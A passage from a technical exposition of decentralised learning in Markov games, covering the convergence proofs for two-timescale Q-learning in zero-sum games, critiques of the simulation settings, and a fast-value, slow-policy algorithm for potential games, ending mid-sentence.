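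$$\frac{dV}{dt} \;\le\; -V + \sum_{i=1,2} b^i\cdot R_i b^{-i} + \sum_{i=1,2} b^i\cdot\frac{dR_i}{dt}\,\pi^{-i}.$$

Suppose that no payoff entry changes faster than $\delta$ per unit of time on the policies' timescale. The new term is then at most $2\delta$, so even if the stage game stays exactly zero-sum, the calculation shows only that $V$ eventually falls to about $2\delta$. Each payoff entry contains $\gamma$ times an average of next-state values, so $\delta$ is at most $\gamma$ times the speed of the fastest-moving value estimate. If the value estimates move as fast as the policies, $\delta$ need not shrink and the proof does not establish convergence. Slowing the estimates relative to the policies makes the new term vanish.

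The middle term is also a problem. It disappears in a repeated zero-sum game because the players' rewards are exactly opposed. In a fully decentralised Markov game, each player keeps its own value estimates without seeing the other's, so the two sets need not be negatives of each other. When they are not, the players are learning in a stage game that is not quite zero-sum, even though the rewards are.

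The noise also differs between repeated games and Markov games. In a repeated game, each play draws new actions from the current policies, and the resulting errors have mean zero given the past. In a Markov game, the current state depends on the previous one, so the errors are correlated over time, and the players may visit some states much more often than others. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that two coupled updates stay bounded and converge under this kind of noise, without forcing the estimates back into a fixed range. The proof bounds the fast variable by the largest value that the slow one has reached so far. It still requires each of the two limiting equations to have a single attracting fixed point, which for a Markov game has to come from the structure of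 the game.

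## Fast action values and slow state values in zero-sum games

In Sayin and colleagues' method, each player learns the values of its own actions quickly, with the divided updates of individual Q-learning, and the values of states slowly. This keeps the stage games almost fixed while the players learn to play them. Two earlier methods also learned action values faster than state values, but they required each player to see the other's policy or actions.

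### Predecessors that needed to see the opponent

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, work in continuous time. Both players know both current policies in every state, and they share one list $u$ of state values. Let $f_{s,u}(\pi)$ be player 1's expected payoff in the stage game at $s$ when the next states have the values $u$. The dynamics are

$$\frac{d\pi^i(s)}{dt} = b^i(s) - \pi^i(s), \qquad \frac{du(s)}{dt} = \frac{f_{s,u}(\pi(s)) - u(s)}{t},$$

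where $b^i(s)$ is an exact best response in that stage game. The policies adjust at a constant rate, while the state values slow down in proportion to $1/t$. Each stage game is always zero-sum and changes more and more slowly, so the players' combined gain from deviating in it tends to zero. The state values then converge to the equilibrium values, and the policies to the set of stationary equilibria.

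Leslie and colleagues also state that the error in the state values is at most a constant times $1/t$, but the error can shrink more slowly than this. Suppose both players in a one-state game of matching pennies start with the even mix and $u$ starts at 1. The even mix is a best response to itself, so the policies can stay there, and the second equation becomes $du/dt = -(1-\gamma)u/t$, which has the solution $t^{-(1-\gamma)}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error takes ten billion units of time to fall to a tenth of its initial size.

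Players who know both policies could instead calculate the exact state values for those policies at every moment. Perkins tried this in 2013, but proved convergence only for sufficiently impatient players. Treating a whole stationary policy as one choice in a one-shot game also has a limitation. The convergence results that Leslie and colleagues considered for such games need each player's payoff to be concave in its own choice, and discounted payoffs often are not. In their example, a single player can wait, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward of 1 and an even chance of moving to a state where the reward is −4 for ever. If the player acts with probability $\rho$ at each stage and $\gamma = 0.5$, the payoff, scaled by $1-\gamma$, is $-2\rho/(2+\rho)$. This is 0 for never acting and −0.67 for always acting. At $\rho = 1/2$ it is −0.40, which is below the average of the two, so the payoff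 is not concave in $\rho$.

A second process in the same paper is closer to actual play. The game moves from state to state, and each player best-responds to a belief about the opponent's policy in the current state, then adjusts that belief towards the action the opponent takes. The proof requires every state to lead directly to every other with positive probability, whatever the players do. A third process also raises the discount factor towards 1, more slowly than the other updates, to find the value of the game for very patient players.

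The shared list $u$ is convenient for the proofs, but two opponents who learn independently would have no reason to keep one. In *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2020), each player has its own beliefs and its own table of values for joint actions. At each visit to a state, a player takes the best action against its belief, then moves the belief towards the opponent's observed action by a step $\alpha$. It updates its value table by a smaller step $\beta$, valuing each next state at the most it could earn there against its current belief.

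Because the players maximise separately, their stage games are no longer exactly zero-sum. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, suppose each player believes that the other plays action 1 with probability 0.6. Row, who wants to match, then expects 0.2 from action 1, and Column, who wants to differ, expects 0.2 from action 2. Their expected payoffs sum to 0.4, although their actual payoffs always sum to zero. This error spreads to the payoff tables of every state that can lead to this one.

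Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar nevertheless prove that the beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium with probability 1 if the game visits every state infinitely often and $\beta_c/\alpha_c \to 0$. They also study players who see each other's actions but do not know the rewards or transition probabilities. These players choose at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and the limiting error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. For the two-state game, the bound on the error in the joint-action values is $72\varepsilon$. If players choose at random in 1% of stages, this bound is 0.72, which is larger than either state's equilibrium value.

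A fully decentralised player can use neither method.

| Method | What a player sees of the opponent | State values | Stage games while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie and colleagues, first process | current policy in every state | one shared list | always zero-sum |
| Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar | actions | separate for each player | zero-sum only in the limit |
| Sayin and colleagues (2021) | nothing | separate for each player | zero-sum only in the limit, if the temperature falls to zero |

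### The algorithm line by line

In the 2021 algorithm, each player keeps a list $\hat q(s,\cdot)$ of estimated local action values, an estimated state value $\hat v(s)$, and a count $c(s)$ of visits for every state $s$. Every estimate starts between $-D$ and $D$, where $D = R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R$ is the known bound on rewards. At each stage, each player takes the following steps.

1. Observe the current state $s$.
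2. Return to the previous state $s^-$, where the player took action $a^-$ with probability $\pi^-(a^-)$ and received $r^-$. Update the value of that action:
$$\hat q(s^-,a^-) \leftarrow \hat q(s^-,a^-) + \min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha_{c(s^-)}}{\pi^-(a^-)}\Big\}\big(r^- + \gamma\,\hat v(s) - \hat q(s^-,a^-)\big).$$
3. Add 1 to $c(s)$.
4. Calculate the smoothed best response $\pi = \mathrm{br}_\tau(\hat q(s,\cdot))$ at temperature $\tau_{c(s)}$, and draw an action from it.
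5. Receive the reward, and update the value of the current state:
$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \beta_{c(s)}\big(\pi\cdot\hat q(s,\cdot) - \hat v(s)\big).$$

All other estimates stay unchanged. The action-value update comes one stage late because it depends on the next state. It uses the slow estimate $\hat v(s)$ for that state's value, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use the largest current action value there. That largest value changes at the fast speed, so using it would make the payoff tables change at the fast speed too.

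The state-value update adds no sampling noise, because it uses the expected value of the player's whole policy, which the player can calculate exactly from its own estimates. Each update moves an estimate part or all of the way towards a number between $-D$ and $D$, so no estimate leaves this range. Stochastic approximation requires the estimates to be bounded in this way.

Both players follow the same steps with the same sequences $\alpha_c$, $\beta_c$ and $\tau_c$, so they don't have to decide which of them learns slowly. The memory each player needs does not depend on the opponent's number of actions. With 20 states and 10 actions per player, each player stores 240 numbers, while a table over joint actions would need 2,000.

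The state values imply a payoff table for every stage game:

$$\hat Q^i(s,a) = r^i(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat v^i(s').$$

The player cannot calculate this table. But if the opponent uses $\pi^{-i}$ at $s$, the expected change in each local action value, once the cap of 1 no longer applies, is

$$\alpha_{c(s)}\Big(\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\,\hat Q^i(s,a^i,a^{-i}) - \hat q^i(s,a^i)\Big).$$

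This is the expected update of individual Q-learning in a repeated game with payoff table $\hat Q^i(s,\cdot)$. We can call this table player $i$'s perceived game at $s$, although the player never stores it.

### One update at state A

In the two-state game with $\gamma = 0.5$, suppose that Row is at A with action values (0, 0), so it plays each action with probability 1/2. It plays action 1, Column does too, and Row receives 1. The game moves to B, which Row currently values at 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the divided step is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and the new estimate for action 1 is

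$$0 + 0.2\,(1 + 0.5\times 0.4 - 0) = 0.24.$$

At temperature 0.2, softmax gives action 1 a probability of $e^{1.2}/(e^{1.2}+1)\approx 0.77$, so Row's policy at A changes from (0.50, 0.50) to about (0.77, 0.23) after one observation. On the next visit to A, Row's policy has an estimated value of $0.77\times 0.24\approx 0.18$. If $\beta = 0.05$ and the state value was 0, the state value rises to only 0.009.

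Column received −1 in the same round. Suppose it also played action 1 with probability 1/2 and had an estimate of 0 for that action, but values B at −0.3. Its new estimate for action 1 is $0.2\,(-1-0.5\times 0.3) = -0.23$. If both players value A at zero, their perceived payoffs add up to $0.5\times\tfrac34\times(0.4-0.3) = 0.0375$ for a match at A and to 0.0125 for a mismatch. Their perceived games are therefore not exactly zero-sum, even though both players used the same rule on the same round of a zero-sum game.

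### Reachability and uneven visits

The players can improve their estimates for a state only if the game keeps returning to it. If the game entered a state it never left, the players would stop learning about all the others. Sayin and colleagues use one of two conditions to rule this out.

- **Weaker reachability:** for any two states, at least one sequence of joint actions leads from the first to the second with positive probability within a fixed number of stages.
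- **Stronger reachability:** every sequence of joint actions does so.

The weaker condition is enough if the temperature stays above a positive limit, because every action then keeps a minimum probability and the necessary sequence of actions keeps recurring. If the temperature falls to zero, the players may almost stop using an action in that sequence, so the theorem requires the stronger condition. The two-state game satisfies the stronger condition because any joint action in either state can lead to either state. If a match were the only way from A to B, the game would satisfy only the weaker condition, because a long run of mismatches could keep it at A.

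Even if the game returns to every state, it may visit some much more often than others. The step sizes depend on each state's own count, and the usual condition $\beta_c/\alpha_c\to 0$ compares the two steps only at equal counts. Suppose that $\alpha_c = c^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_c = c^{-0.9}$, and that the game has visited A a million times and B a thousand times. The state-value step at B is then 0.0020, about eight times the action-value step at A, which is 0.00025. The value of B, which should be nearly constant while a player learns at A, can therefore change faster than the action values at A.

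Sayin and colleagues therefore add a condition on the step sizes. For any fraction $M$ and any small ratio $\kappa$, once a state has been visited $c$ times, for large enough $c$, the state-value step at another state may exceed $\kappa\alpha_c$ only if the other state has been visited at most $Mc$ times. The reachability conditions ensure that no state falls behind for ever, since the game reaches any given state within each block of $n$ stages with at least some fixed probability.

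The number of visits that counts as "enough" must also grow no faster than a polynomial in $1/\kappa$. This condition deals with long absences from A, during which the value of B may change many times and the changes add up. But the probability of an absence longer than $t$ blocks falls geometrically with $t$, faster than any polynomial grows.

Powers $\alpha_c = c^{-\rho_\alpha}$ and $\beta_c = c^{-\rho_\beta}$ satisfy the condition whenever $0.5<\rho_\alpha<\rho_\beta\le 1$, but how soon the condition has an effect depends greatly on the exponents. The visit counts for $M=\kappa=0.1$ are given below.

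| Exponents $\rho_\alpha$, $\rho_\beta$ | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.9 | about 2.2 million |
| 0.9, 1.0 | $10^{20}$ |

### Two ways to set the temperature

In both versions of the theorem, the temperature never rises, and its changes become negligible compared with $\alpha_c$. In the first version, the temperature tends to a positive limit $\varepsilon$. Every action's probability then has a fixed positive lower bound, so the steps divided by these probabilities are at most a constant times $\alpha_c$, and the usual condition $\sum_c\alpha_c^2<\infty$ controls the noise.

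In the second version the temperature tends to zero, and so may the probabilities of some actions. With $m$ actions and estimates between $-D$ and $D$, softmax guarantees each action a probability of at least $e^{-2D/\tau}/m$. A divided step can therefore be as large as $m\,\alpha_c\,e^{2D/\tau_c}$, and the squares of these steps must have a finite sum. Sayin and colleagues ensure this by requiring, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and some constant $C'$,

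$$\sum_c\alpha_c^{2-\rho}<\infty, \qquad \alpha_c^{\rho}\,e^{4D/\tau_c}\le C'.$$

Together these bound the squared steps by a constant times $\alpha_c^{2-\rho}$. The exponential restricts how fast the players can lower the temperature. If $\alpha_c = c^{-\rho_\alpha}$, a schedule that satisfies the condition is

$$\tau_c = \frac{\bar\tau}{1+\bar\tau\,\dfrac{\rho_\alpha\rho}{4D}\ln c},$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the starting temperature. It falls only logarithmically, and more slowly still when $D$ is large.

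### Convergence of values and of average policies

Theorem 1 in the 2021 paper concerns two players who both use the algorithm in a zero-sum Markov game. Let $v^i_*$ be player $i$'s equilibrium value function, and let $\xi$ be the largest value of $\ln(|A^1_s||A^2_s|)$ over the states, where $|A^i_s|$ is player $i$'s number of actions at $s$. Under the weaker reachability condition, with limiting temperature $\varepsilon$, the value estimates satisfy

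$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\big|\hat v^i_k(s) - v^i_*(s)\big| \le \varepsilon\,\xi\,g, \qquad g = \frac{2+\lambda-\lambda\gamma}{(1-\lambda\gamma)(1-\gamma)},$$

for every player and state with probability 1. Here $\lambda$ is a number between 1 and $1/\gamma$ that appears only in the proof. Under the stronger condition, with a temperature that falls to zero, the estimates converge to $v^i_*(s)$ exactly.

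The result for policies concerns a weighted average of the smoothed best responses that a player has used in each state. At each visit to $s$, the average $\hat\pi^i(s)$ moves a fraction $\alpha_{c(s)}$ of the way towards the current policy. If both players used these average policies, the most that either could gain by deviating alone would eventually be at most

$$\varepsilon\,\xi\,h, \qquad h = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(4\gamma g + \frac{2(1+\lambda)}{1-\lambda\gamma}\Big),$$

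under the first set of conditions, and would tend to zero under the second.

The theorem does not guarantee that the policies played converge, so it is not a last-iterate result. Low temperatures make those policies very sensitive to errors in the action-value estimates. At B in the two-state game, Row's equilibrium policy is (1/3, 2/3). Softmax at temperature 0.01 produces this policy only if Row's estimate for action 2 exceeds that for action 1 by 0.007. An error of 0.02 in that difference would change the probability of action 1 to about 0.06 or 0.79, depending on the error's direction.

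Both bounds are smallest when $\lambda$ is close to 1. The table gives the limits of $g$ and $h$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1, which are the factors that multiply $\varepsilon\xi$.

| Discount factor | Multiplier for values | Multiplier for average policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 210 | 7,960 |
| 0.99 | 20,100 | 8.0 million |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy bound is useful only at extremely low temperatures. Values can be as large as $R/(1-\gamma)$, which accounts for only one of the three factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in $h$.

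### Learning against an opponent who settles down

A corollary shows that the algorithm is rational. If the opponent's policy converges to a stationary policy that gives every action positive probability, the learner's value estimates converge to the value of a best response, and its average policy converges to a best response. With a positive limiting temperature, both results hold up to errors of the same form as before, with $\xi$ replaced by the logarithm of the largest number of actions the learner has in any state.

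The proof treats the opponent as part of the environment, so its actions become random events that affect the rewards and transitions. It then adds a dummy second player with only one action, so the two-player theorem applies.

This distinguishes the algorithm from Minimax-Q, which learns a policy that is safe against the worst opponent. If Column settles on playing action 1 at A four times in five, as in the earlier example, Minimax-Q would still lead Row to the even mix there, worth 1/6. The decentralised algorithm would lead Row towards the best response, worth about 1.04.

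### Why the estimates converge

The proof, in *Supplementary Materials for "Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games"*, first isolates a single state. Between one visit to $s$ and the next, the state values elsewhere may change, but the conditions on visits and step sizes make this change negligible compared with the action-value step at $s$. On the fast clock, the players' action values at $s$ therefore follow

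$$\frac{dq^1}{dt} = Q^1 b^2 - q^1, \qquad \frac{dq^2}{dt} = Q^2 b^1 - q^2, \qquad b^i = \mathrm{br}_\tau(q^i),$$

with the perceived payoff tables $Q^1$ and $Q^2$ held constant. These are the equations of individual Q-learning in a repeated game.

The difficulty is that this repeated game need not be zero-sum. Sayin and colleagues measure how far it is from zero-sum, with an allowance for the temperature, by

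$$\zeta = \max_a\big|Q^1(a)+Q^2(a)\big| + \tau\ln(|A^1||A^2|).$$

They then use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every solution until it reaches zero. Its main part is the positive part of

$$L = \sum_{i=1,2}\max_\mu\big\{\mu\cdot q^i+\tau H(\mu)\big\} - \lambda\zeta,$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The sum is what the two players together expect to earn, including the entropy terms. Differentiating gives

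$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -(L+\lambda\zeta) + \sum_{i=1,2}\big(b^i\cdot Q^i b^{-i} + \tau H(b^i)\big) \le -L-(\lambda-1)\zeta.$$

The inequality holds because the players' combined payoff in the perceived games, plus the entropy terms, cannot exceed $\zeta$. Since $\lambda>1$, $L$ falls whenever it is positive and, once it reaches zero or below, never becomes positive again. The players' combined expectation therefore ends up no higher than about $\lambda\zeta$.

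A second part of the Lyapunov function is the squared mismatch between each player's action values and the values of those actions against the opponent's weighted average policy. It decays like $e^{-2t}$, much as the corresponding mismatch does in individual Q-learning.

On the slow clock, the next step is to show that the perceived games become zero-sum. Let $\bar v(s) = \hat v^1(s)+\hat v^2(s)$, and let $E$ be the largest size of this sum over all states. The true rewards cancel, so the two perceived payoffs for any joint action add up to at most $\gamma E$ in size. The fast dynamics then push each $\bar v(s)$ towards a number no larger than

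$$\lambda\gamma E + \lambda\tau\ln(|A^1_s||A^2_s|),$$

apart from an error that vanishes. The proof chooses $\lambda$ below $1/\gamma$, so that $\lambda\gamma<1$ and $E$ keeps shrinking until only the temperature term remains. In the two-state game, if $E = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1.1$ and the temperature is close to zero, the next target is at most 0.055. If the temperature tends to zero, so does $E$, although neither player ever compares its estimates with the other's.

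The players do not need to know that the game is zero-sum, but this step fails if it isn't. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar bound the resulting error for their version with observed actions and known rewards. If the sum of the two rewards never exceeds $d$ in absolute value, the error in the joint-action values is eventually at most $d(1+\gamma)/(\gamma(1-\gamma)^2)$, which is $12d$ when $\gamma = 0.5$.

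The last stage uses the map $T$ from Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which replaces each state's value with the equilibrium value of its stage game. $T$ is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest difference between two lists of state values to at most $\gamma$ times its size, as in the rounds calculated earlier for the two-state game. This is because a player who keeps its old equilibrium policy when the payoff table changes can still guarantee the old value minus the largest change in any entry.

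Once the perceived games are nearly zero-sum, each player's estimated value $\pi\cdot\hat q$ is close to the equilibrium value of its perceived game. The state-value update becomes

$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s)+\beta_{c(s)}\big((T\hat v)(s)-\hat v(s)+e\big),$$

where $e$ is the remaining tracking error. This is Shapley's procedure in small steps, applied only to the state that the game is visiting. If every value estimate is within $x$ of its correct value, each update moves one of them towards a point within $\gamma x+|e|$ of its correct value. After enough visits to every state, all the estimates are close to that smaller range, and the argument can start again from there. The errors eventually shrink to at most $|e|/(1-\gamma)$. The proof bounds $|e|$ in the limit by $\varepsilon\xi(2+\lambda-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\lambda\gamma)$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the value bound in the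 theorem.

### The simulations and their temperatures

Sayin and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times in randomly generated games with five states, three actions per player and a discount factor of 0.6. The first case satisfied the weaker reachability condition, and the temperature converged to a positive limit. The second satisfied the stronger condition, and the temperature tended to zero. The value estimates settled near the equilibrium values in the first case and approached them in the second, and they varied less between runs as learning went on.

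Although the games had five states, only one had sizeable rewards. The random rewards in state $s$ were multiplied by $e^{s^2}$, with the states numbered 1 to 5, and then scaled so that the largest was 1. Rewards in state 4 were therefore only about 0.0001 times as large as those in state 5, and those in states 1 to 3 were smaller still. In the other four states, players had to learn almost entirely from their chances of reaching state 5. This is a reasonable test of whether values spread from one state to another, but it gives little evidence about games with important immediate conflicts in several states.

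In the first case the limiting temperature was 0.0002. With three actions each, $\xi = \ln 9\approx 2.20$, and $\lambda = 1.1$ gives $g\approx 17.9$ and $h\approx 139$. The bounds are therefore

$$0.0002\times 2.20\times 17.9\approx 0.008 \quad\text{for values}, \qquad 0.0002\times 2.20\times 139\approx 0.06 \quad\text{for average policies}.$$

These are small compared with the largest possible value, which is 2.5. But the temperature after $c$ visits to a state is $45{,}000/c$ plus a term that tends to 0.0002. It is still 0.045 after a million visits, and takes 225 million to fall to twice its limit. If the players stopped lowering the temperature after a million visits, the theorem would guarantee only that the values end up within about 1.8 of the true ones.

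In the second case the temperature started at 0.07, with $\rho_\alpha = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $D = 2.5$. The schedule becomes

$$\tau_c = \frac{0.07}{1+0.00441\ln c}.$$

After a million visits, $\ln c$ is 13.8 and the temperature has fallen by about 6%, to 0.066. Halving the temperature takes roughly $10^{98}$ visits, so in any feasible run the players are in effect learning at a fixed temperature. The results must therefore be good because a temperature near 0.07 has little effect on the values in these games. At 0.066, the fixed-temperature bound on the value error is about 2.6, which is larger than any value in the game.

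The two speeds had little time to separate either. The step sizes were $\alpha_c = c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta_c = c^{-1}$, so $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ is still 0.25 after a million visits. With these exponents, it also takes $10^{20}$ visits to pass the test for uneven visits in the earlier table.

A larger simulation had 20 states, 10 actions per player and a discount factor of 0.5. Sayin and colleagues again report convergence both when the temperature tended to zero and when it stopped falling at 0.02. In both cases the temperature started at 0.1 and followed the same logarithmic formula, which reaches 0.02 only after about $10^{363}$ visits. The temperatures were therefore identical in practice, so the comparison cannot show what difference the limit makes.

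Like Borkar's theorem, Theorem 1 does not bound the error after a given number of steps, and the conditions that guarantee an exact limit can make that limit irrelevant to any real run. The result for a temperature with a positive limit is more useful for choosing a temperature in practice, although its bound may be very loose.

Learning also slows as the discount factor $\gamma$ rises. Even if the players always found the equilibrium of the current stage game, with value steps of $1/c$ an initial error shared by all states would shrink only in proportion to $c^{-(1-\gamma)}$ after $c$ visits to each state. After a million visits, 0.4% of the error remains when $\gamma = 0.6$, but 25% remains when $\gamma = 0.9$. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later analysed a variant of these dynamics after finitely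 many samples.

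## Fast action values and slow policies in potential games

Sayin and colleagues' proof relies on every zero-sum stage game having a single equilibrium value, but a potential game can have equilibria with different values. Suppose that in the two-state game Column receives the same reward as Row instead of the opposite one. If both players always choose action 1, states A and B are worth 3.33 and 5.11 to each of them. If they choose action 1 at A and action 2 at B, both states are worth 2, and neither player can gain by deviating alone. The zero-sum equilibrium, in which both players randomise, is also still an equilibrium, worth 1/6 at A and 1/2 at B. If the players learned quickly at B while the state values stayed fixed, they could settle on either action, and the direction in which the state values then moved would depend on which action they had settled on.

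A potential game instead has a potential function $\Phi$. If players keep making changes that raise their own values, they jointly increase $\Phi$ without knowing it. To find such changes, each player needs to know how good its actions are under everyone's current policies. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore have each player update its action-value estimates quickly and its policy slowly, a design they take from single-agent actor-critic methods.

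### The algorithm step by step

Each player $i$ stores estimates $\hat q(s,\cdot)$ of its local Q-function and a separate policy $\pi^i(s)$ for every state $s$. It also keeps a count $n(s)$ of visits to $s$ and a count $\tilde n(s,a^i)$ of the times it has taken action $a^i$ there. A fixed number $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 sets how often the player explores.

Suppose the player took action $a^-$ in state $s^-$, received $r^-$ and now observes the state $s$. It then takes the following steps.

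1. Add 1 to $n(s^-)$ and to $\tilde n(s^-,a^-)$.
2. Update the value of the action just taken, with the fast step size $\alpha$:
$$\hat q(s^-,a^-) \leftarrow \hat q(s^-,a^-) + \alpha_{\tilde n(s^-,a^-)}\big(r^- + \gamma\,\pi^i(s)\cdot\hat q(s,\cdot) - \hat q(s^-,a^-)\big).$$
3. Find the action with the highest estimate at $s^-$, let $b$ be the policy that always takes it, and move towards $b$ with the slow step size $\beta$:
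$$\pi^i(s^-) \leftarrow \pi^i(s^-) + \beta_{n(s^-)}\big(b - \pi^i(s^-)\big).$$
4. With probability $1-\theta_i$, draw the next action from $\pi^i(s)$. Otherwise, choose an action uniformly at random.

The target $b$ is the best one-stage deviation, meaning the best action to take once in state $s^-$ if everyone, including the player, follows the current policies from the next stage on. It need not be a full best response, because a player who planned to deviate forever might prefer a different action now. The player does not have to solve that longer problem, and repeated one-stage improvements eventually achieve the same result.

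If $\beta_n = 1/n$, the policy in a state is the average of all the targets $b$ so far. A player whose favourite action changes after 1,000 visits needs another 1,000 visits to halve the probability of the old action.

The action counter partly compensates for less frequent updates to rarely played actions, which Sayin and colleagues address by dividing the step size by the action's probability. If a player takes an action in a fraction $f$ of its visits to a state, then after $n$ visits it has updated the action's value estimate about $fn$ times. With $\alpha_n = n^{-\rho}$, the average step per visit is about $f\cdot(fn)^{-\rho} = f^{1-\rho}n^{-\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.6$, the estimate for an action with probability 0.05 moves about a third as fast as the estimate for one with probability 0.95. If both used the same step size, it would move only one nineteenth as fast. Although the counter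 corrects only part of the imbalance, its steps never exceed 1, so this method needs no cap.

Here is one update in the common-interest version of the two-state game, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha_n = n^{-0.6}$, $\beta_n = n^{-0.9}$ and $\theta_i = 0.1$. A player at A has estimates (0.5, 0.4) and the policy (0.5, 0.5). On its twentieth visit it takes action 1 for the tenth time, receives 1 and arrives at B. Its estimates at B are (1.2, 0.8) and its policy there is (0.25, 0.75), so it values B at 0.9. The fast step is $10^{-0.6}\approx 0.25$, and the new estimate is

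$$0.5 + 0.25\,(1 + 0.5\times 0.9 - 0.5) \approx 0.74.$$

Action 1 has the highest estimate, and the slow step is $20^{-0.9}\approx 0.067$, so the policy's probability of action 1 rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. In the worked example for the zero-sum method, the same probability rose from 0.50 to 0.77 after one observation, while the state value hardly changed.

### What stands still under each ordering

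Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the zero-sum method orders the speeds the other way. Both methods learn action values quickly, but the zero-sum method also updates policies quickly, while theirs updates state values quickly.

| | Zero-sum method | Potential-game method |
|---|---|---|
| Changes quickly | action values and policies | action values, and the state values they imply |
| Changes slowly | state values | policies |
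| Looks fixed to the fast update | the payoff table of each stage game | everybody's policy |
| Fast update approaches | a smoothed equilibrium of each stage game | the true values of the current policies |
| Slow update follows | Shapley's procedure | best-response dynamics |

When all policies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary MDP and only has to evaluate its current policy. Its estimates have a single correct limit in every Markov game, so the fast half of this algorithm doesn't need a potential function. The zero-sum method has to find an equilibrium on the fast timescale, which is much harder, and it succeeds because the stage games are nearly zero-sum.

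The difficulty now lies in the slow policy updates. Once the estimates are accurate, each player's policy drifts towards its best one-stage deviation, while the values always match the current policies. For zero-sum games, Perkins could prove that essentially this process converges only when the players are sufficiently impatient. In a potential game, the potential function $\Phi$ provides the argument that was missing in the zero-sum case.

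### Why everyone can move at once

It is not obvious that simultaneous improvements should add up to an improvement. Consider a repeated game with the rewards of state B, shared by both players. They receive 3 if both play action 1, 1 if both play action 2 and −1 otherwise. If player 1 plays action 1 with probability $x$ and player 2 does so with probability $y$, the expected reward is

$$6\big(x-\tfrac13\big)\big(y-\tfrac13\big)+\tfrac13.$$

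Suppose that player 1 always plays action 1 and player 2 always plays action 2, so both receive −1. Each would do better to switch if the other did not. If both switch completely, their actions still differ and they still receive −1, and they can repeat this forever.

If each player instead moves only a fraction $\beta$ of the way, the reward rises by $6\beta - 6\beta^2$. The first term comes from the two separate improvements, and the second comes from the interference between them, which is negligible when $\beta$ is small. The reward rises by 0.54 when $\beta = 0.1$ but does not change when $\beta = 1$. In the continuous limit, $y$ passes 1/3 while $x$ is still 2/3, after which both players prefer action 1 and move towards the better equilibrium.

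Slow policies therefore keep the value estimates accurate and prevent simultaneous policy changes from interfering with one another. *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games* (Chen, 2026) avoids this interference by instead letting only one agent update its policy at a time. Results from single-agent reinforcement learning then carry over to Markov potential games, but the turns require a coordinator, which fully decentralised players don't have.

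### The values track the policies

The proof starts on the fast clock. With all policies fixed, the expected update moves $\hat q$ towards $F\hat q$, where

$$(Fq)(s,a^i) = \bar r^i(s,a^i) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p^i(s'\mid s,a^i)\;\pi^i(s')\cdot q(s',\cdot).$$

The bars denote averages over the other players' actions, as in the induced MDP. Like Shapley's map $T$, $F$ is a contraction, so it has one fixed point, which attracts the estimates. That fixed point is the player's local Q-function, apart from a small effect of exploration.

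This conclusion requires the player to keep trying every action in every state. The policy update shifts probability towards a single action and would eventually make the others vanishingly rare, so the algorithm explores at a constant rate. With two players, two actions each and $\theta_i = 0.1$, every joint action has probability at least $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ at each stage. Under the weaker reachability condition, the game therefore keeps returning to every state.

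### The policies follow a differential inclusion

On the slow clock, the target $b$ jumps from one action to another as soon as their values cross, and when two actions are exactly tied, any mixture of them is a valid target. An ordinary differential equation cannot describe this, since it assigns one direction to each point. A differential inclusion assigns a set of permitted directions instead, and a solution is any path that always moves in a permitted direction. In this case

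$$\frac{d\pi^i(s)}{dt} \in \big\{\,w(s)\,(b-\pi^i(s)) \;:\; \eta\le w(s)\le 1,\;\; b \text{ maximises } b\cdot q^i_\pi(s,\cdot)\,\big\}.$$

The factor $w(s)$ accounts for the game visiting some states more often than others, and $\eta>0$ is the lowest relative speed of any state. Maheshwari and colleagues link the random process to the inclusion using Perkins and Leslie's 2013 theorem, which covers updates that change only some entries at each stage.

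With the visit counters, these relative speeds differ less between states than the visit frequencies do. If $\beta_n = n^{-0.9}$ and the game visits one state a hundred times as often as another, the policy in the rarer state moves about 0.63 times as fast on average. With $\beta_n = 1/n$, the two policies move equally fast on average.

### The potential as a Lyapunov function

The potential now serves the same purpose as the entropy-regularised Nash gap in a repeated zero-sum game, but it increases along solutions instead of decreasing. This follows from two standard lemmas in single-agent reinforcement learning.

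Let the starting state come from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every state positive probability, and let $\Phi(\mu,\pi)$ be the corresponding average of $\Phi(s,\pi)$. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to $s$ when a visit $k$ stages ahead counts as $\gamma^k$. Finally, let

$$G^i(s) = \max_{a^i} q^i_\pi(s,a^i) - v^i_\pi(s)$$

be player $i$'s gain from its best one-stage deviation at $s$, which is never negative.

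The policy-gradient lemma gives the effect of a small change of policy on a player's value. When only player $i$ changes, $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as that player's value, so for small simultaneous changes the players' contributions add up. Along the inclusion,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Phi(\mu,\pi) = \sum_i\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,w(s)\,G^i(s).$$

No term is negative, so the potential never falls. We still need to show that it rises at some minimum positive rate whenever a player could gain much by deviating.

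For this the proof uses the performance-difference lemma, which covers changes of any size. If player $i$ switches from $\pi^i$ to $\tilde\pi^i$ for good and the others stay put, its value changes by

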